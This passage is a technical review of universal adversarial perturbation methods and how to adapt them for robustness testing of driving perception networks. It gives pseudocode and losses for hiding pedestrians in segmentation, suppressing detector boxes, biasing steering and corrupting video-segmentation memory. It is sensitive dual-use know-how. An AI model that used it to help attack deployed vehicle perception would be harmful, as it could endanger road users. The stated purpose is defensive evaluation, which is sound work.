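The logarithm makes doubling a weakly responding layer's activity count as much as doubling a strongly responding layer's, so the optimiser can't satisfy the objective by exciting a single layer. Mopuri and Garg found that using the product of the layers' activations gives stronger patterns than using their sum.

```
r = random values between -ε and ε
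repeat until L stops falling:
    feed r into the network and compute L from the layer activations
    change r by one optimiser step that lowers L
    cut every value of r back to the range from -ε to ε
    every 300 steps: scale r down to half the range
```

The last line halves the pattern because most values soon reach the limit, and the cut would then cancel every further change in the same direction. Halving keeps the pattern's structure and lets the optimiser continue changing those values.

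The method took 54 to 128 seconds on three networks, 50 to 108 times faster than the original loop. Its fooling rates were 82% on VGG-F and 81% on CaffeNet, but only 56% on GoogLeNet, 47% on VGG-16 and 44% on VGG-19. One reason for the weak results is that strong activations need not lead to a wrong label. The follow-up paper, *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu, 2018), gives another reason. The network receives inputs between −10 and 10 while the pattern is being computed, but between 0 and 255 when the pattern is used, so a real photograph can mask its effect.

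They therefore optionally add the pattern to random noise with the mean and range of real images, or to real images if any are available. *Ask, Acquire and Attack*, which Chaubey and colleagues describe in their survey, makes substitute training images, called class impressions, by adjusting noise until the network confidently assigns it to a chosen class. This raised the fooling rate on VGG-19 to 73%, which suggests that much of the weakness comes from the lack of images.

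"Data-free" methods use no images in the loss, but they can still use images to decide which version of the pattern to save. Mopuri and Garg used 1,000 held-out images for this. Mopuri and colleagues used 1,000 photographs from an unrelated collection, which is a fairer assumption about what an attacker would have. A vehicle manufacturer testing its own network has plenty of camera frames, so it has little reason to choose a data-free method for a white-box test.

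### Trained generators

The fourth family trains a second neural network, the generator, to produce the pattern. Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, feed the generator *G* one fixed random image *z*. They scale its output to the budget and add the result to the training images:

$$r=G(z)\cdot\min\left(1,\ \frac{\varepsilon}{\|G(z)\|_p}\right)$$

Gradients flow back through the network under test, whose weights stay fixed, into the generator, whose weights change.

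```
z = one random image, kept throughout
G = generator with random weights
for each batch B of training images:
    r = G(z), scaled to the budget
    L = average over B of -log(cross-entropy of the network on x + r)
    change the weights of G by one step that lowers L
keep r and discard G
```

The logarithm in the loss has a similar effect to the cap β, since an image that the network already gets badly wrong adds less and less to the total.

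Because *z* never changes, training the generator just adjusts the pixels indirectly. But each weight affects many pixels at once, which probably favours coherent shapes over scattered dots. One pattern for VGG-16 under the Euclidean norm has something like a bird in its top left corner.

Other generators take a new random input each time and learn to produce many different patterns. One of them, NAG, adds a loss term that favors patterns with different effects inside the attacked network, because otherwise the generator may produce nearly the same pattern for every input. Chaubey and colleagues list a fooling rate of 83.8% for NAG on VGG-19. Varied patterns are useful in a test because they show whether a network has one weakness or several.

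This family needs the same images and access as gradient ascent but requires more decisions, starting with the generator's design. In most of their experiments, Poursaeed and colleagues got better results from a generator built of residual blocks than from a U-Net, another common design for image-to-image tasks. A poorly suited generator produces a weaker attack. Under the Euclidean norm, their pattern for ResNet-152 fooled 79.5% of images, compared with 88.5% for the original loop.

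They also stress speed, reporting as little as 0.28 milliseconds per image for a classifier. That figure is for image-specific perturbations, where the trained generator has to run again for each image. A universal perturbation requires only one output, so the relevant figure is the training time, which they do not give.

### What the published averages cover

*Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models* (Hashemi, Bär and colleagues, 2020) has the most convenient comparison of these methods. It combines fooling rates from the earlier methods' original publications with results for a new method, which uses a generator like that of Poursaeed and colleagues and an extra loss on the network's first layer, intended to improve transfer. All figures are for white-box attacks at ε = 10. The last column, added for this report, is the average over the two networks for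 which all five methods have results.

| Method | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | Third network | Published average | VGG-16 and VGG-19 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Feature Fool | 47.1% | 43.6% | 29.8% (ResNet-152) | 40.2% | 45.4% |
| Class impressions | 71.6% | 72.8% | 60.7% (ResNet-152) | 68.4% | 72.2% |
| Original loop | 78.3% | 77.8% | 84.0% (ResNet-152) | 80.0% | 78.1% |
| Generative Adversarial Perturbations | 83.7% | 80.1% | 82.7% (Inception-v3) | 82.2% | 81.9% |
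| Hashemi and colleagues | 95.7% | 94.0% | 90.4% (ResNet-152) | 93.4% | 94.9% |

One entry differs from the 2020 table, which lists the 82.7% for Generative Adversarial Perturbations under ResNet-152. In their own paper, Poursaeed and colleagues report that number for Inception-v3 and give no result for ResNet-152 at this budget. The 80% and 82% averages therefore cover different networks. The correction doesn't change the order of the methods, but the generator's advantage over the original loop is four percentage points, measured on two closely related networks.

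The 40% for Fast Feature Fool also depends heavily on which networks are included. It averages 62% over the five networks in its own paper, and the original loop averages 84% on the same five. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 22 because two of those networks, VGG-F and CaffeNet, are shallow and easy to disturb without images.

The table omits gradient ascent because Shafahi and colleagues report accuracy, which does not determine the fooling rate. Accuracy on VGG-16 fell from 70.9% to 22.5%, so the pattern changed at least 48.4% of the predictions. The true share could be far higher, since it also includes images that the network already misclassified and now assigns to a different wrong class.

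The best result also needs some caution. Hashemi and colleagues chose the weight of the first-layer loss using a second set of 10,000 training images. On that set, the fooling rate for VGG-19 was 71.9% without the extra loss and 93.8% with it, but the rates for ResNet-18 were almost equal, at 88.9% and 89.2%. The table gives a single figure per setting, so an unlucky training run could explain part of the VGG-19 difference. Either way, the measured vulnerability of VGG-19 changed by 22 points after a modest change to the loss, although the network itself was the same.

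The ranking above is as of October 2020 and covers only convolutional classifiers from 2015 or earlier. It may not hold for some newer perception systems, which use vision transformers. These networks cut the image into patches and relate each patch to all the others. A loss that excites convolutional layers, for instance, has no exact counterpart in them. Anyone testing a vision transformer should try at least two methods and keep the strongest result.

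### Choosing the settings

Gradient ascent is a sensible default for a white-box test with recorded frames because it is fast and has few settings. A generator is useful as a second method to check the result. The remaining choices can change the result about as much as the choice of algorithm.

The purpose of the test sets the upper limit of the budget, but testing at a single value of ε gives little information. Poursaeed and colleagues attacked FCN-8s, a segmentation network, on Cityscapes with untargeted universal patterns. The mIoU was 12.8% at ε = 5, 4.0% at ε = 10 and 2.1% at ε = 20. Two networks of quite different robustness could both score near zero at ε = 10, and smaller budgets would show the difference better. The tester should compute a new pattern for each budget, since halving a pattern made for ε = 10 gives the best one for ε = 5 only if the network is linear. If the test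 covers image data as a camera delivers it, the perturbed values must be whole numbers between 0 and 255, so the tester should round and clip them before measuring the effect.

Both the number and the kind of training images matter. Shafahi and colleagues found that the attack became much stronger once there were more images than classes. Street segmentation easily meets this condition because it has a few dozen classes at most, but the finding comes from whole-image classification and may not carry over to frames that contain many objects. Metzen and colleagues warn of overfitting, because a universal pattern has as many adjustable values as the image. At half the Cityscapes resolution, that is about 1.6 million values against 2,975 training images. The obvious remedy is to add more frames, which are easy to collect because they need no labels.

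A perturbation can be much less effective if it is computed on images unlike those it is tested on. Mopuri and Garg ran the original loop for GoogLeNet on photographs of places instead of ImageNet pictures, and the fooling rate on ImageNet was 28%, compared with the 79% Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had reached using ImageNet pictures. A perturbation computed on sunny motorway frames may likewise understate a network's weakness in a city at night. Even a large set of frames can have little variety, because consecutive video frames are nearly identical. At 20 frames per second, 10,000 of them cover little more than eight minutes of driving, so it is better to take a few frames from each of many drives.

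The number of iterations should depend on how the attack progresses. With a step of one grey level and a budget of 10, a pixel value needs at least ten updates to reach the limit, and many values will need more because they change direction on the way. Shafahi and colleagues used 10 passes for their larger training sets, 40 for 1,000 or 2,000 images and 100 for 500 images, so that small sets still gave the optimiser enough updates. A practical rule is to continue until the damage on images outside the training set stops growing, then double the number of passes once to check that it has stopped.

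Reordering the training images leads to a different pattern, so restarts guard against an unlucky run. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared five such patterns for GoogLeNet, and the normalised inner product of any two (1 for identical patterns, 0 for unrelated ones) was at most 0.1. Mopuri and Garg gained between 2.3 and 2.5 percentage points on three deeper networks by starting from a finished VGG-F pattern instead of random values. Since the test is meant to find the worst case, the tester should keep the strongest pattern and state how much the runs differed.

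When a tester keeps the strongest of several patterns, that pattern scores highest partly because it happens to suit the images used to compare them. The tester therefore needs separate frames for computing the patterns, choosing among them and reporting the result. Hashemi and colleagues used 10,000 images for the first step, another 10,000 for the second and 50,000 for the third. With driving data, the tester has to split the frames by drive or, better, by city, because held-out images are hardly new if neighbouring frames from the same drive are in another set.

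Running the researchers' released code is safest, because printed descriptions contain mistakes. Shafahi and colleagues print a version of the original loop in which the test for whether an image still needs a push is reversed. Followed literally, this version would never change the blank starting pattern, so every network would appear perfectly robust. Their own results are unaffected because they ran the original code. Accounts of the data-free method by Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu also disagree. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) describes halving the pattern after every iteration, while Chaubey and colleagues make the halving depend on how many pixel values have reached the limit. A quick check on any implementation is to attack a network with a published result, such as VGG-16 at ε = 10, and see whether the fooling rate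 is close to the published one.

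## Adapting the computation to segmentation, detection and driving outputs

The algorithms described so far change one label per image. A segmentation network instead labels every pixel, an object detector returns a variable-length list of boxes, and some driving networks output a steering angle. For these outputs, the tester has to decide what counts as a failure and write it into the loss.

### Conflicts between pixels

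The easiest adaptation for segmentation is to average the cross-entropy over all pixels and then use gradient ascent as before, but this average gives large areas more weight. A pedestrian covering 2,000 of the 524,288 pixels in a half-resolution Cityscapes frame takes up less than half a percent of the frame, so disrupting the predictions for road and buildings usually increases the loss far more.

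In segmentation, each output label depends on a large region of the input image, and the regions for different labels largely overlap. A change that moves one pixel's prediction towards its target label can therefore move another's away. For this reason, *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (Metzen et al., 2017) describes the existence of universal perturbations as more surprising for segmentation than for classification.

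Cross-entropy makes the conflict worse because pixels that already have the wanted label still contribute to its gradient. The gradient with respect to the wanted class's score has size 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives that class. A pixel at *p* = 0.8 contributes 0.2 and a pixel at *p* = 0.05 contributes 0.95, so five pixels that already have the wanted label can outweigh one that doesn't.

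Metzen and colleagues set a pixel's loss to zero once the network assigns the target label a probability above τ = 0.75. Shafahi and colleagues cap the loss for each whole image at β, which has a similar effect.

### A fixed false scene and a missing class

A targeted attack on segmentation needs a complete false map to aim at. Metzen and colleagues built two kinds.

The fixed-scene target is one segmentation map for all frames, so the perturbation is meant to make the network output the same street whatever the camera records. One proposed use is against a surveillance camera, whose output would keep showing an empty shop during a burglary. Bär and colleagues point out that in a vehicle, a fixed output would go unnoticed only while the vehicle stands still. For driving, the fixed scene is therefore more useful for searching for a shared fault than for imitating an attacker.

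The hidden-class target changes with the scene. To build it, the tester takes the network's own prediction for the clean image and replaces each pedestrian label with the label of the nearest non-pedestrian pixel, so a person standing in front of a wall is relabelled as wall. This requires only the network and recorded frames, not correct labels.

Hiding pedestrians and preserving everything else are separate aims, and a weight ω balances them. Let *I* be all pixels, *P* the pixels that the network labels as pedestrian in the clean image, *B* the remaining pixels, and *t<sub>i</sub>* the target label of pixel *i*. The attack minimises

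$$L(r)=\frac{1}{|I|}\Big[\omega\sum_{i\in P}\ell_i(x+r,t_i)+(1-\omega)\sum_{i\in B}\ell_i(x+r,t_i)\Big]$$

If pedestrians cover 1% of the frame, the background has 99 times their total weight at ω = 0.5, where every pixel counts equally. At ω = 0.99 the two totals are equal, and at ω = 0.9999 the pedestrians have about 101 times the total weight of the background.

To limit overfitting, Metzen and colleagues can also compute a small tile and repeat it across the frame. A tile of 512 by 512 pixels fits twice into a half-resolution frame, which halves the number of adjustable values from about 1.6 million to about 0.8 million. The whole procedure is short:

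```
tile = 0
repeat 60 times:
    r = tile, repeated across the frame
    g = gradient of L(r), averaged over all training images and all copies of the tile
    tile = tile - sign(g)                   # one grey level per step
    cut every value of the tile back to the range from -ε to ε
```

The minus sign is needed because the attack lowers the loss for the target output instead of raising the loss for the correct one. For the fixed scene, Metzen and colleagues left out the weight and the tiling. A repeated tile could hardly produce a scene with different objects on its left and right sides.

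### Results on unseen street images

Metzen and colleagues attacked FCN-8s, which builds on the classifier VGG-16 and reached an mIoU of 64.8% on half-resolution Cityscapes images. They computed the fixed-scene pattern on all 2,975 training images and the hidden-pedestrian pattern on the 1,700 that contain pedestrians. The table shows each pattern's effect on validation images, which they had not used in the computation.

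| Budget ε | Fixed scene: pixels that match the false map | Hidden class: pedestrian pixels hidden | Hidden class: background pixels kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.9% | 34% | 94% |
| 5 | 80.3% | 81% | 85% |
| 10 | 91.0% | 92% | 86% |
| 20 | 96.3% | 93% | 87% |

At ε = 10, the fixed-scene pattern produced 91.0% agreement between the network's output and a segmentation map of a street scene unrelated to the image. Agreement was 92.7% on the training images, so there was hardly any overfitting. Metzen and colleagues attributed this to the many training images and the unchanging target. When they fed the network the pattern without a photograph, the output strongly resembled the target scene.

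Part of the 60.9% agreement at ε = 2 would probably exist without any perturbation, because street images tend to have road at the bottom and buildings at the sides.

For the hidden-pedestrian pattern, the 86% of background pixels that kept their labels (last column) matters as much as the 92% of pedestrian pixels that were hidden. About one background pixel in seven changed its label, or roughly 70,000 pixels per frame. Metzen and colleagues concede that the resulting maps look uneven and would probably make a person suspicious on closer inspection. The share of pedestrians hidden may also differ from 92%, because one person close to the car covers more pixels than several in the distance.

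The weight ω had a large effect. These are again validation results at ε = 10:

| Weight ω | Pedestrian pixels hidden | Background pixels kept |
|---|---|---|
| None (all pixels equal) | 41% | 96% |
| 0.9 | 70% | 94% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 91% |
| 0.999 | 88% | 89% |
| 0.9999 | 92% | 86% |

A tester who had left the loss unweighted would have concluded that the network keeps most pedestrian pixels at this budget.

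Metzen and colleagues also varied the number of training images for the hidden-pedestrian pattern from 100 to 1,700. With more images or smaller tiles, the pattern hid more pedestrian pixels on validation data, but smaller tiles also damaged the background segmentation more. On the training images, the attack hid nearly all pedestrian pixels at every image count and tile size. Its failures on new images therefore came mostly from overfitting, and a tester who trained the pattern on few frames would underestimate the model's weakness.

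Image-specific perturbations hid pedestrians and preserved the background almost perfectly. Hiding pedestrians therefore does not require damaging the background, and Metzen and colleagues suspect that better optimisation or another way of limiting overfitting would reduce this damage for universal perturbations too.

These figures describe one old network, apart from a brief trial of the patterns on a second network and a second dataset. Bär and colleagues later used the hidden-class target on ICNet, but only for image-specific perturbations. In their two example images, pedestrians or cars disappeared while the other classes remained.

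The universal pattern for ICNet came from a later version of Fast Feature Fool. Its data-free loss does not depend on the network's output, so it works for segmentation unchanged. However, the tester cannot control which classes disappear, and the resulting maps no longer look like plausible streets. The pattern removed pedestrians and cars from the maps of four street images, but these are selected examples, so they show that the failure can happen but not how often it does.

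### Suppressing a detector's boxes

An object detector proposes boxes, gives each a probability for every class, and reports the boxes above a confidence threshold. The failure that matters most for driving is a missing box, so a natural loss is the total confidence of all the boxes.

Teli and Oh (2021), in *Resilience of Autonomous Vehicle Object Category Detection to Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, took such a loss from an earlier algorithm, Universal Dense Object Suppression. Like the original loop for classifiers, it adds up corrections made for single images. For each image *x*, it looks for the correction *v* that solves

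$$\min_v\ \sum_n P(b_n\mid x+r+v)+\|r+v\|$$

Here *r* is the universal pattern so far, *b<sub>n</sub>* are the boxes the detector still returns, and *P* is the probability of each box's most likely class. The second term keeps the pattern small. The earlier algorithm also raised the probability of "background", but Teli and Oh dropped that term because some detectors don't output a background probability.

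They attacked Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector design from 2015, with a separate pattern for each of five classes, including only that class's boxes in the sum. The images came from COCO, a general photo collection. They kept an image only if the detector found at least one object of the class before the attack, a sensible precaution for any detector test because it keeps an ordinary miss from counting as a success.

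Teli and Oh measured the share of images in which the detector under attack still finds at least one object with a confidence above 0.7, and the average number of objects it still finds per image. Persons were the most resilient class on both measures, whether they raised the budget or gave the optimiser more passes. As the budget grew, cars came next, followed by traffic lights, trucks and stop signs. With more passes, the rest of the order changed, and stop signs moved from last to second on the first measure.

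At a budget that Teli and Oh call imperceptible, the detector missed every class except persons in most images. This does not show that pedestrians are safe, because COCO has far more training samples for persons (64,115) than for cars (12,251) or stop signs (1,734). The order in which classes fail as the budget grows follows the sample counts, except that traffic lights and trucks swap places. With five classes this could be a coincidence, but it suggests that the ranking depends on the training data as much as on the objects. Photographs with several people may also make the first measure easier to pass, since detecting one of them is enough.

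Teli and Oh used images from the detector's training set because these offer more correct detections to attack. A vehicle processes only new images, on which the ranking of classes might differ. Metzen and colleagues had already made a segmentation network miss 92% of pedestrian pixels, so a high robustness rank for persons in detection does not imply robustness in segmentation.

A universal pattern has a fixed size, but detectors accept images of many sizes. *Towards cross-task universal perturbation against black-box object detectors in autonomous driving* (2020) trains a generator, then either resizes its patterns or combines them ("pile-up") before adding them to the images. The attack targets Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3. A repeated tile like the one for FCN-8s could also fill an image of any size.

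### Steering and acceleration

End-to-end driving networks turn camera images directly into control values such as steering angles. A steering angle of 4.1° instead of 4.0° is hardly a failure, so the definition of a universal perturbation needs a threshold δ. If *m(x)* is the network's output for image *x*, a perturbation *r* counts as universal when |*m(x + r)* − *m(x)*| > δ for most images.

Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *UniAda*, attack steering and acceleration with the same pattern. (The work is older than this version suggests, since the journal version of *UniAda* appeared in 2024.) For each control *i* they choose a direction *d<sub>i</sub>*, which is +1 or −1, and minimise

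$$L_i(x,r)=\frac{1}{\beta}\exp\left(-\frac{d_i\,[m_i(x+r)-m_i(x)]}{\beta}\right)$$

The loss falls as the output moves in the chosen direction, and β sets how sharply it falls. Here β is 2 and is unrelated to the earlier cap. Once a frame's steering angle has moved far enough, its loss is close to zero, so the optimiser focuses on frames whose angles have moved less. The confidence cut-off has the same effect for pixels.

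Steering and acceleration can conflict just as pixels can. Zhang and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of the two losses and adjust the weights *a<sub>i</sub>* at every step by reducing

$$f_i=\left|N_i-\bar N\,q_i^{\gamma}\right|$$

*N<sub>i</sub>* is the size of the weighted gradient for control *i*, and *N̄* is the average over both controls. The ratio *q<sub>i</sub>* is the fraction of its initial loss that control *i* still has, divided by the average fraction for both. If steering lags, its *q* rises above 1, and the method increases its weight to give it a larger gradient. The exponent γ, set to 10, determines how strongly the method corrects an imbalance. In one clip, the acceleration error grew first while steering barely moved, and the weight then shifted to steering until the steering error grew too.

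The attack targeted CILR and CILRS, two imitation-learning networks from 2019, on seven simulated clips, and MotionTransformer, from 2022, on seven real clips. It was meant to make the car turn right and speed up. Errors in the opposite direction count as negative, and the acceleration output is converted into km/h.

| Network | Budget ε | Mean steering error | Frames off by more than 3.5° | Mean speed error | Mean speed error with equal weights |
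|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CILRS | 2 | 29.2° | 96.3% | 22.3 km/h | 21.9 km/h |
| CILR | 2 | 25.6° | 90.5% | 19.6 km/h | 17.4 km/h |
| MotionTransformer | 5 | 3.5° | 33.5% | 11.0 km/h | 1.1 km/h |

With equal weights, MotionTransformer's speed output looks almost immune.

The most serious limitation in calling these patterns "universal" is that Zhang and colleagues computed a new one for each clip and tested it on that same clip. The clips had between 15 and 66 frames, so at 20 frames per second the longest covered little more than three seconds of driving. The results show that one pattern can mislead a network throughout a short scene, but not that it would work on a different street. Metzen and colleagues did show for segmentation that a pattern can work on unseen images.

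The weaker result for MotionTransformer is also hard to interpret because the network, the footage and the budget all differ from the other two rows. MotionTransformer takes optical flow (the apparent motion between frames) as a second input, which Zhang and colleagues did not perturb. In a car, the flow would normally be computed from the tampered images.

On CILRS, an image-specific attack caused a mean steering error of 16.6°, compared with 29.2° for the universal pattern with the same budget. An image-specific attack could always use the universal pattern, so a fully optimised one would do at least as well. The image-specific attack was therefore not fully optimised, and the 12.6° gap is weak evidence about the network. All of these errors come from recorded frames, in which a wrong steering angle does not affect the next image.

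### Video networks with a memory

*Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation* (Shen, Liu and Ding, 2026) covers much newer networks. In video object segmentation, a prompt such as a mask, point, box or phrase marks an object at the start, and the network follows that object through the video. It stores features of the object in a memory and compares each new frame with them.

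Earlier attacks on such networks tried to empty the predicted mask. Shen and colleagues found that a mask can be empty after the network rounds its values to yes or no, while the unrounded values still contain traces of the object. Those traces enter the memory, so the network may recover the object a few frames later.

Their attack therefore aims at the memory itself. Let *E* be the memory feature of the clean first frame, *E*<sub>∅</sub> the feature the network would store if the frame contained no object, *E<sub>r</sub>* the feature under the perturbation, and *n* the number of values in it. The loss for the first frame is

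$$\frac{\|E_r-E_\varnothing\|_2^2}{n}+\exp\left(-\frac{10\,\|E_r-E\|_2^2}{n}\right)$$

The first loss term pulls the stored feature towards "no object", and the second pushes it away from the clean feature. In later frames, the network's features normally peak where the object is, so another loss term flattens the peaks by reducing the features' variance across the image. The same pattern has to both corrupt the stored feature and flatten the later peaks. The computation starts with the first frame alone and adds later frames afterwards, because an intact memory would keep restoring the object.

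Shen and colleagues computed a separate pattern for each network on videos from YouTube-VOS, with a budget of 10 grey levels, and tested the patterns on other collections, including DAVIS17. The scores below combine region overlap and contour accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100, for objects marked with a mask.

| Network | Year | Score without a perturbation | Score with the universal pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
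| XMem | 2022 | 86.2 | 24.0 |
| Cutie-base | 2024 | 87.9 | 18.3 |
| SAM2.1-B+ | 2025 | 89.0 | 12.1 |
| SAM3 | 2025 | 92.2 | 8.4 |

The strongest earlier attack, recomputed for SAM3 with the same data and budget, left a score of 55.4. The same network appears to keep 60% of its performance under the earlier attack's loss but only 9% under the new one. Some of the gap comes from timing. The new pattern first cut the score by at least half after about 5% of the frames that the network normally handles, and it affected 89% of those frames in total. The earlier attack first did so after 53% of the frames and affected 36%.

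Tests that prompt SAM3 with phrases are closer to a vehicle's task than tests that use clicks, because nobody clicks on each pedestrian for a vehicle. Given a phrase, SAM3 has to find every matching object as well as follow it. On one set of videos tested this way, the combined score fell from 29.3 to 0.1.

This is good evidence that universal perturbations still work on recent networks, and on footage unlike the footage used to compute them. It does not repeat the hidden-pedestrian experiment, because the loss has no term that preserves the rest of the scene, and the videos are general footage rather than recordings from vehicles. The 92% for hidden pedestrians still comes from FCN-8s, the class ranking from Faster R-CNN, and the largest steering errors from the two 2019 networks, so none of these results should serve as an estimate for a perception network in a current car.

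### Bird's-eye-view, lidar and depth

Many recent driving systems merge images from several cameras, sometimes with lidar data, into one map seen from above. Xie, Cardenas and Kantarcioglu (2025), in *Identifying and Patching Vulnerabilities of Camera-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, attacked four networks of this type and found all of them vulnerable, including those that use lidar.

The attacks on the camera-only network BEVDet compare the predicted 3D boxes with the true ones on the ground plane and raise the classification loss for each object. They either add a bounded perturbation to the whole image or place a patch at the centre of the object, sized according to the object's outline. Because these attacks depend on the scene, they show that the networks can break, but not that one pattern would break them in most scenes.

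A universal test of a multi-camera network must also specify whether all cameras receive the same pattern or each gets its own, and how many images to alter. Xie and colleagues simulated a vehicle with six cameras. An attacker who has tampered with one camera's data link can alter only that camera's image, while a search for a shared fault can use all six.

Depth estimation is easier to adapt because its output is a number for each pixel. The threshold δ from the steering attack can be reused, for instance as a distance error of more than 10%, but the conflicts between pixels arise again. Lidar needs a new definition of the perturbation because a scan is a list of points whose number and order can change between sweeps, so a tester has no fixed grid on which to add the same values each time. One option is to add the same few false points to every scan, at fixed positions relative to the vehicle.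 The budget would then limit the number and placement of these points instead of a change in grey levels.

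## Testing with perturbations built on another network

Most of the methods described so far use gradients from the network under test, which a tester can't always get. A supplier may withhold the network's weights. A test laboratory may also want to apply one fixed set of perturbations to many manufacturers' networks, without running a new optimisation for each. In both cases, the tester computes the perturbations on a source model and checks whether they transfer to the target model.

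A tester without the weights can still optimise a pattern directly on the supplier's network if the supplier allows unlimited queries. The tester tries many small random changes to the pattern and estimates the gradient from how the outputs respond. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, optimised adversarial patches this way with roughly 6,000 queries each. A full-image universal pattern would probably take more queries, since each estimate has to average over many frames. Building the pattern on another network requires no queries to the supplier's network until the final measurement.

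### What different networks have in common

To find what separately designed networks share, Hashemi and colleagues compared the first six layers of VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-18 and ResNet-152 on the ImageNet validation images. Each filter in a convolutional layer produces a feature map, a grid showing how strongly the filter responds at each position in the image. The researchers averaged each layer's feature maps into one and measured the mean squared difference between networks. In the first layer, the difference between any two networks was at most 0.02. By the sixth layer, it was still only 0.09 between the two VGG networks, but above 2 between a VGG and a ResNet.

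These figures make the first layers look almost identical, but a squared difference is also small when the values are small. The 2020 version of the work by Hashemi and colleagues used structural similarity, an index on which 1 means identical. In the first layer, VGG-16 scored 0.94 against VGG-19 but only 0.58 and 0.57 against the two ResNets, which belong to a different family. The ResNet scores fell to 0.29 and 0.17 in the second layer and were close to zero by the fifth. Averaging the maps also hides differences between individual filters.

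Some methods attack a network's early layers. *TRM-UAP* (2023), which needs no images, leaves out the deeper convolutional layers when computing its pattern because early features are more generic.

### The combined loss

Hashemi and colleagues train a generator like that of Poursaeed and colleagues on one source model, but with a different loss. Let ℓ be the source model's cross-entropy and *A*<sub>1</sub> its averaged first-layer feature map. The generator learns to produce a pattern *r* that minimises the average over the training images of

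$$L(x,r)=-\alpha\,\ell(x+r)-(1-\alpha)\log\|A_1(x+r)\|_2$$

The first term rewards wrong outputs from the source model. The second rewards strong activity in its first layer, where another network is most likely to respond similarly. The second term comes from Fast Feature Fool, but here it covers only the first layer, and the network receives the pattern added to a photograph.

The weight α balances the two terms. Hashemi and colleagues chose its value based on the fooling rate on the source model at ε = 10. The table also gives the average without VGG-19 because that network gained far more from the first-layer term than the others did.

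| α | Average fooling rate, four networks | Average without VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (first-layer term only) | 7.0% | 6.6% |
| 0.6 | 89.3% | 87.9% |
| 0.7 | 91.3% | 90.5% |
| 0.8 | 90.6% | 89.7% |
| 0.9 | 91.2% | 90.9% |
| 1 (cross-entropy only) | 84.7% | 89.0% |

Exciting the first layer has almost no effect by itself, presumably because the later layers can absorb the extra activity. Combined with the cross-entropy at α = 0.7, it adds 6.6 percentage points on average across all the networks, but only about 1.5 across the three other than VGG-19. At α = 0.6, the combined loss does slightly worse on those three than cross-entropy alone.

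More importantly, this is a white-box experiment, so it doesn't measure transfer. Hashemi and colleagues got better evidence by moving the second term from the first layer to each of the next five, computing the patterns on ResNet-18 and testing them on VGG-16. The fooling rate tended to fall as they chose deeper layers, by more than 20% in all, and the decline was weaker when they attacked ResNet-18 itself. One would expect this if shared early features help a pattern transfer.

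They also ran the method of Poursaeed and colleagues on the same pairs of networks. The new loss raised the fooling rate from 70.5% to 86.2% for perturbations built on ResNet-152 and tested on VGG-16, and from 30.3% to 36.3% in the other direction. These gains cannot be attributed entirely to the first-layer term, because the older method also uses the logarithm of the cross-entropy, while the new one uses the cross-entropy itself.

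### The transfer matrix

A transfer matrix lists the source models in its rows and the target models in its columns. This matrix, from Hashemi and colleagues, gives fooling rates on the ImageNet validation images at ε = 10 and α = 0.7. The diagonal holds the white-box results, and the last row gives the highest off-diagonal rate in each column.

| Source model | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-152 |
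|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 95.7% | 86.7% | 50.0% | 36.3% |
| VGG-19 | 84.8% | 94.0% | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 76.5% | 72.2% | 90.5% | 50.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 86.2% | 82.4% | 76.0% | 90.4% |
| Best transferred pattern | 86.2% | 86.7% | 76.0% | 50.5% |

Transfer is highly asymmetric. A perturbation built on ResNet-152 fools VGG-16 on 86.2% of the images, but one built on VGG-16 fools ResNet-152 on only 36.3%. A single similarity score for the two networks could not explain this difference, since it would be the same in both directions.

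Suppose a tester had to assess ResNet-152 as a sealed product, using perturbations built on the other three networks. The best of these would fool it on about half of the images, and the tester might well rank it as the most robust of the four. However, its white-box fooling rate is 90.4%, almost the same as ResNet-18's.

The choice of attack matters as much as the choice of source model. For perturbations built on VGG-16 and tested on ResNet-152, Hashemi and colleagues list results for five older methods, ranging from 27.8% for Fast Feature Fool to 63.4% for the original loop. Their own method, though designed for transfer, ranks fourth of the six at 36.3%. Most of the older figures come from the original papers, which may have used differently trained copies of the networks. With GoogLeNet as the source, the new method reached 61.2% on ResNet-152, more than it did with ResNet-18, so a source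 from the target's own family is not always the best choice.

Hashemi and colleagues advise choosing a deep network as the source. ResNet-152 was the best source for two of its three targets and nearly the best for the third. But it is the only very deep network in the matrix, and depth doesn't explain the results for the other sources, since perturbations built on ResNet-18 transfer to ResNet-152 better than those built on the slightly deeper VGG-19.

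With ResNet-152 as the source and VGG-16 as the target, 1,000 training images were enough for a fooling rate above 60%. But the transferred attack gained more from additional images than the white-box attack did, so a small set of frames would weaken a black-box test more than a white-box one.

### Transfer between segmentation networks

Hashemi and colleagues tested one pair of segmentation networks on half-resolution Cityscapes images, with the compact ERFNet as the source and FCN-8s as the target. Both networks shrink the image to a coarse description and then expand it into a full map, but FCN-8s also passes finer detail directly from its early layers to its later ones. The table gives the mIoU of FCN-8s under untargeted patterns, so lower values mean a stronger attack.

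| Budget ε | Pattern from ERFNet, new loss | Pattern from ERFNet, Poursaeed and colleagues' method | Pattern from FCN-8s itself, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26.4% | 27.3% | 16.2% |
| 5 | 14.8% | 16.4% | 9.8% |
| 10 | 4.1% | 7.0% | 2.0% |
| 20 | 1.5% | 4.3% | 0.3% |

The copy of FCN-8s that Metzen and colleagues trained reached 64.8% on clean images of this size, so a transferred pattern with a budget of only two grey levels probably removes more than half of the network's performance. At ε = 10 the output is useless with or without white-box access, so only the smaller budgets show how much the tester loses without it.

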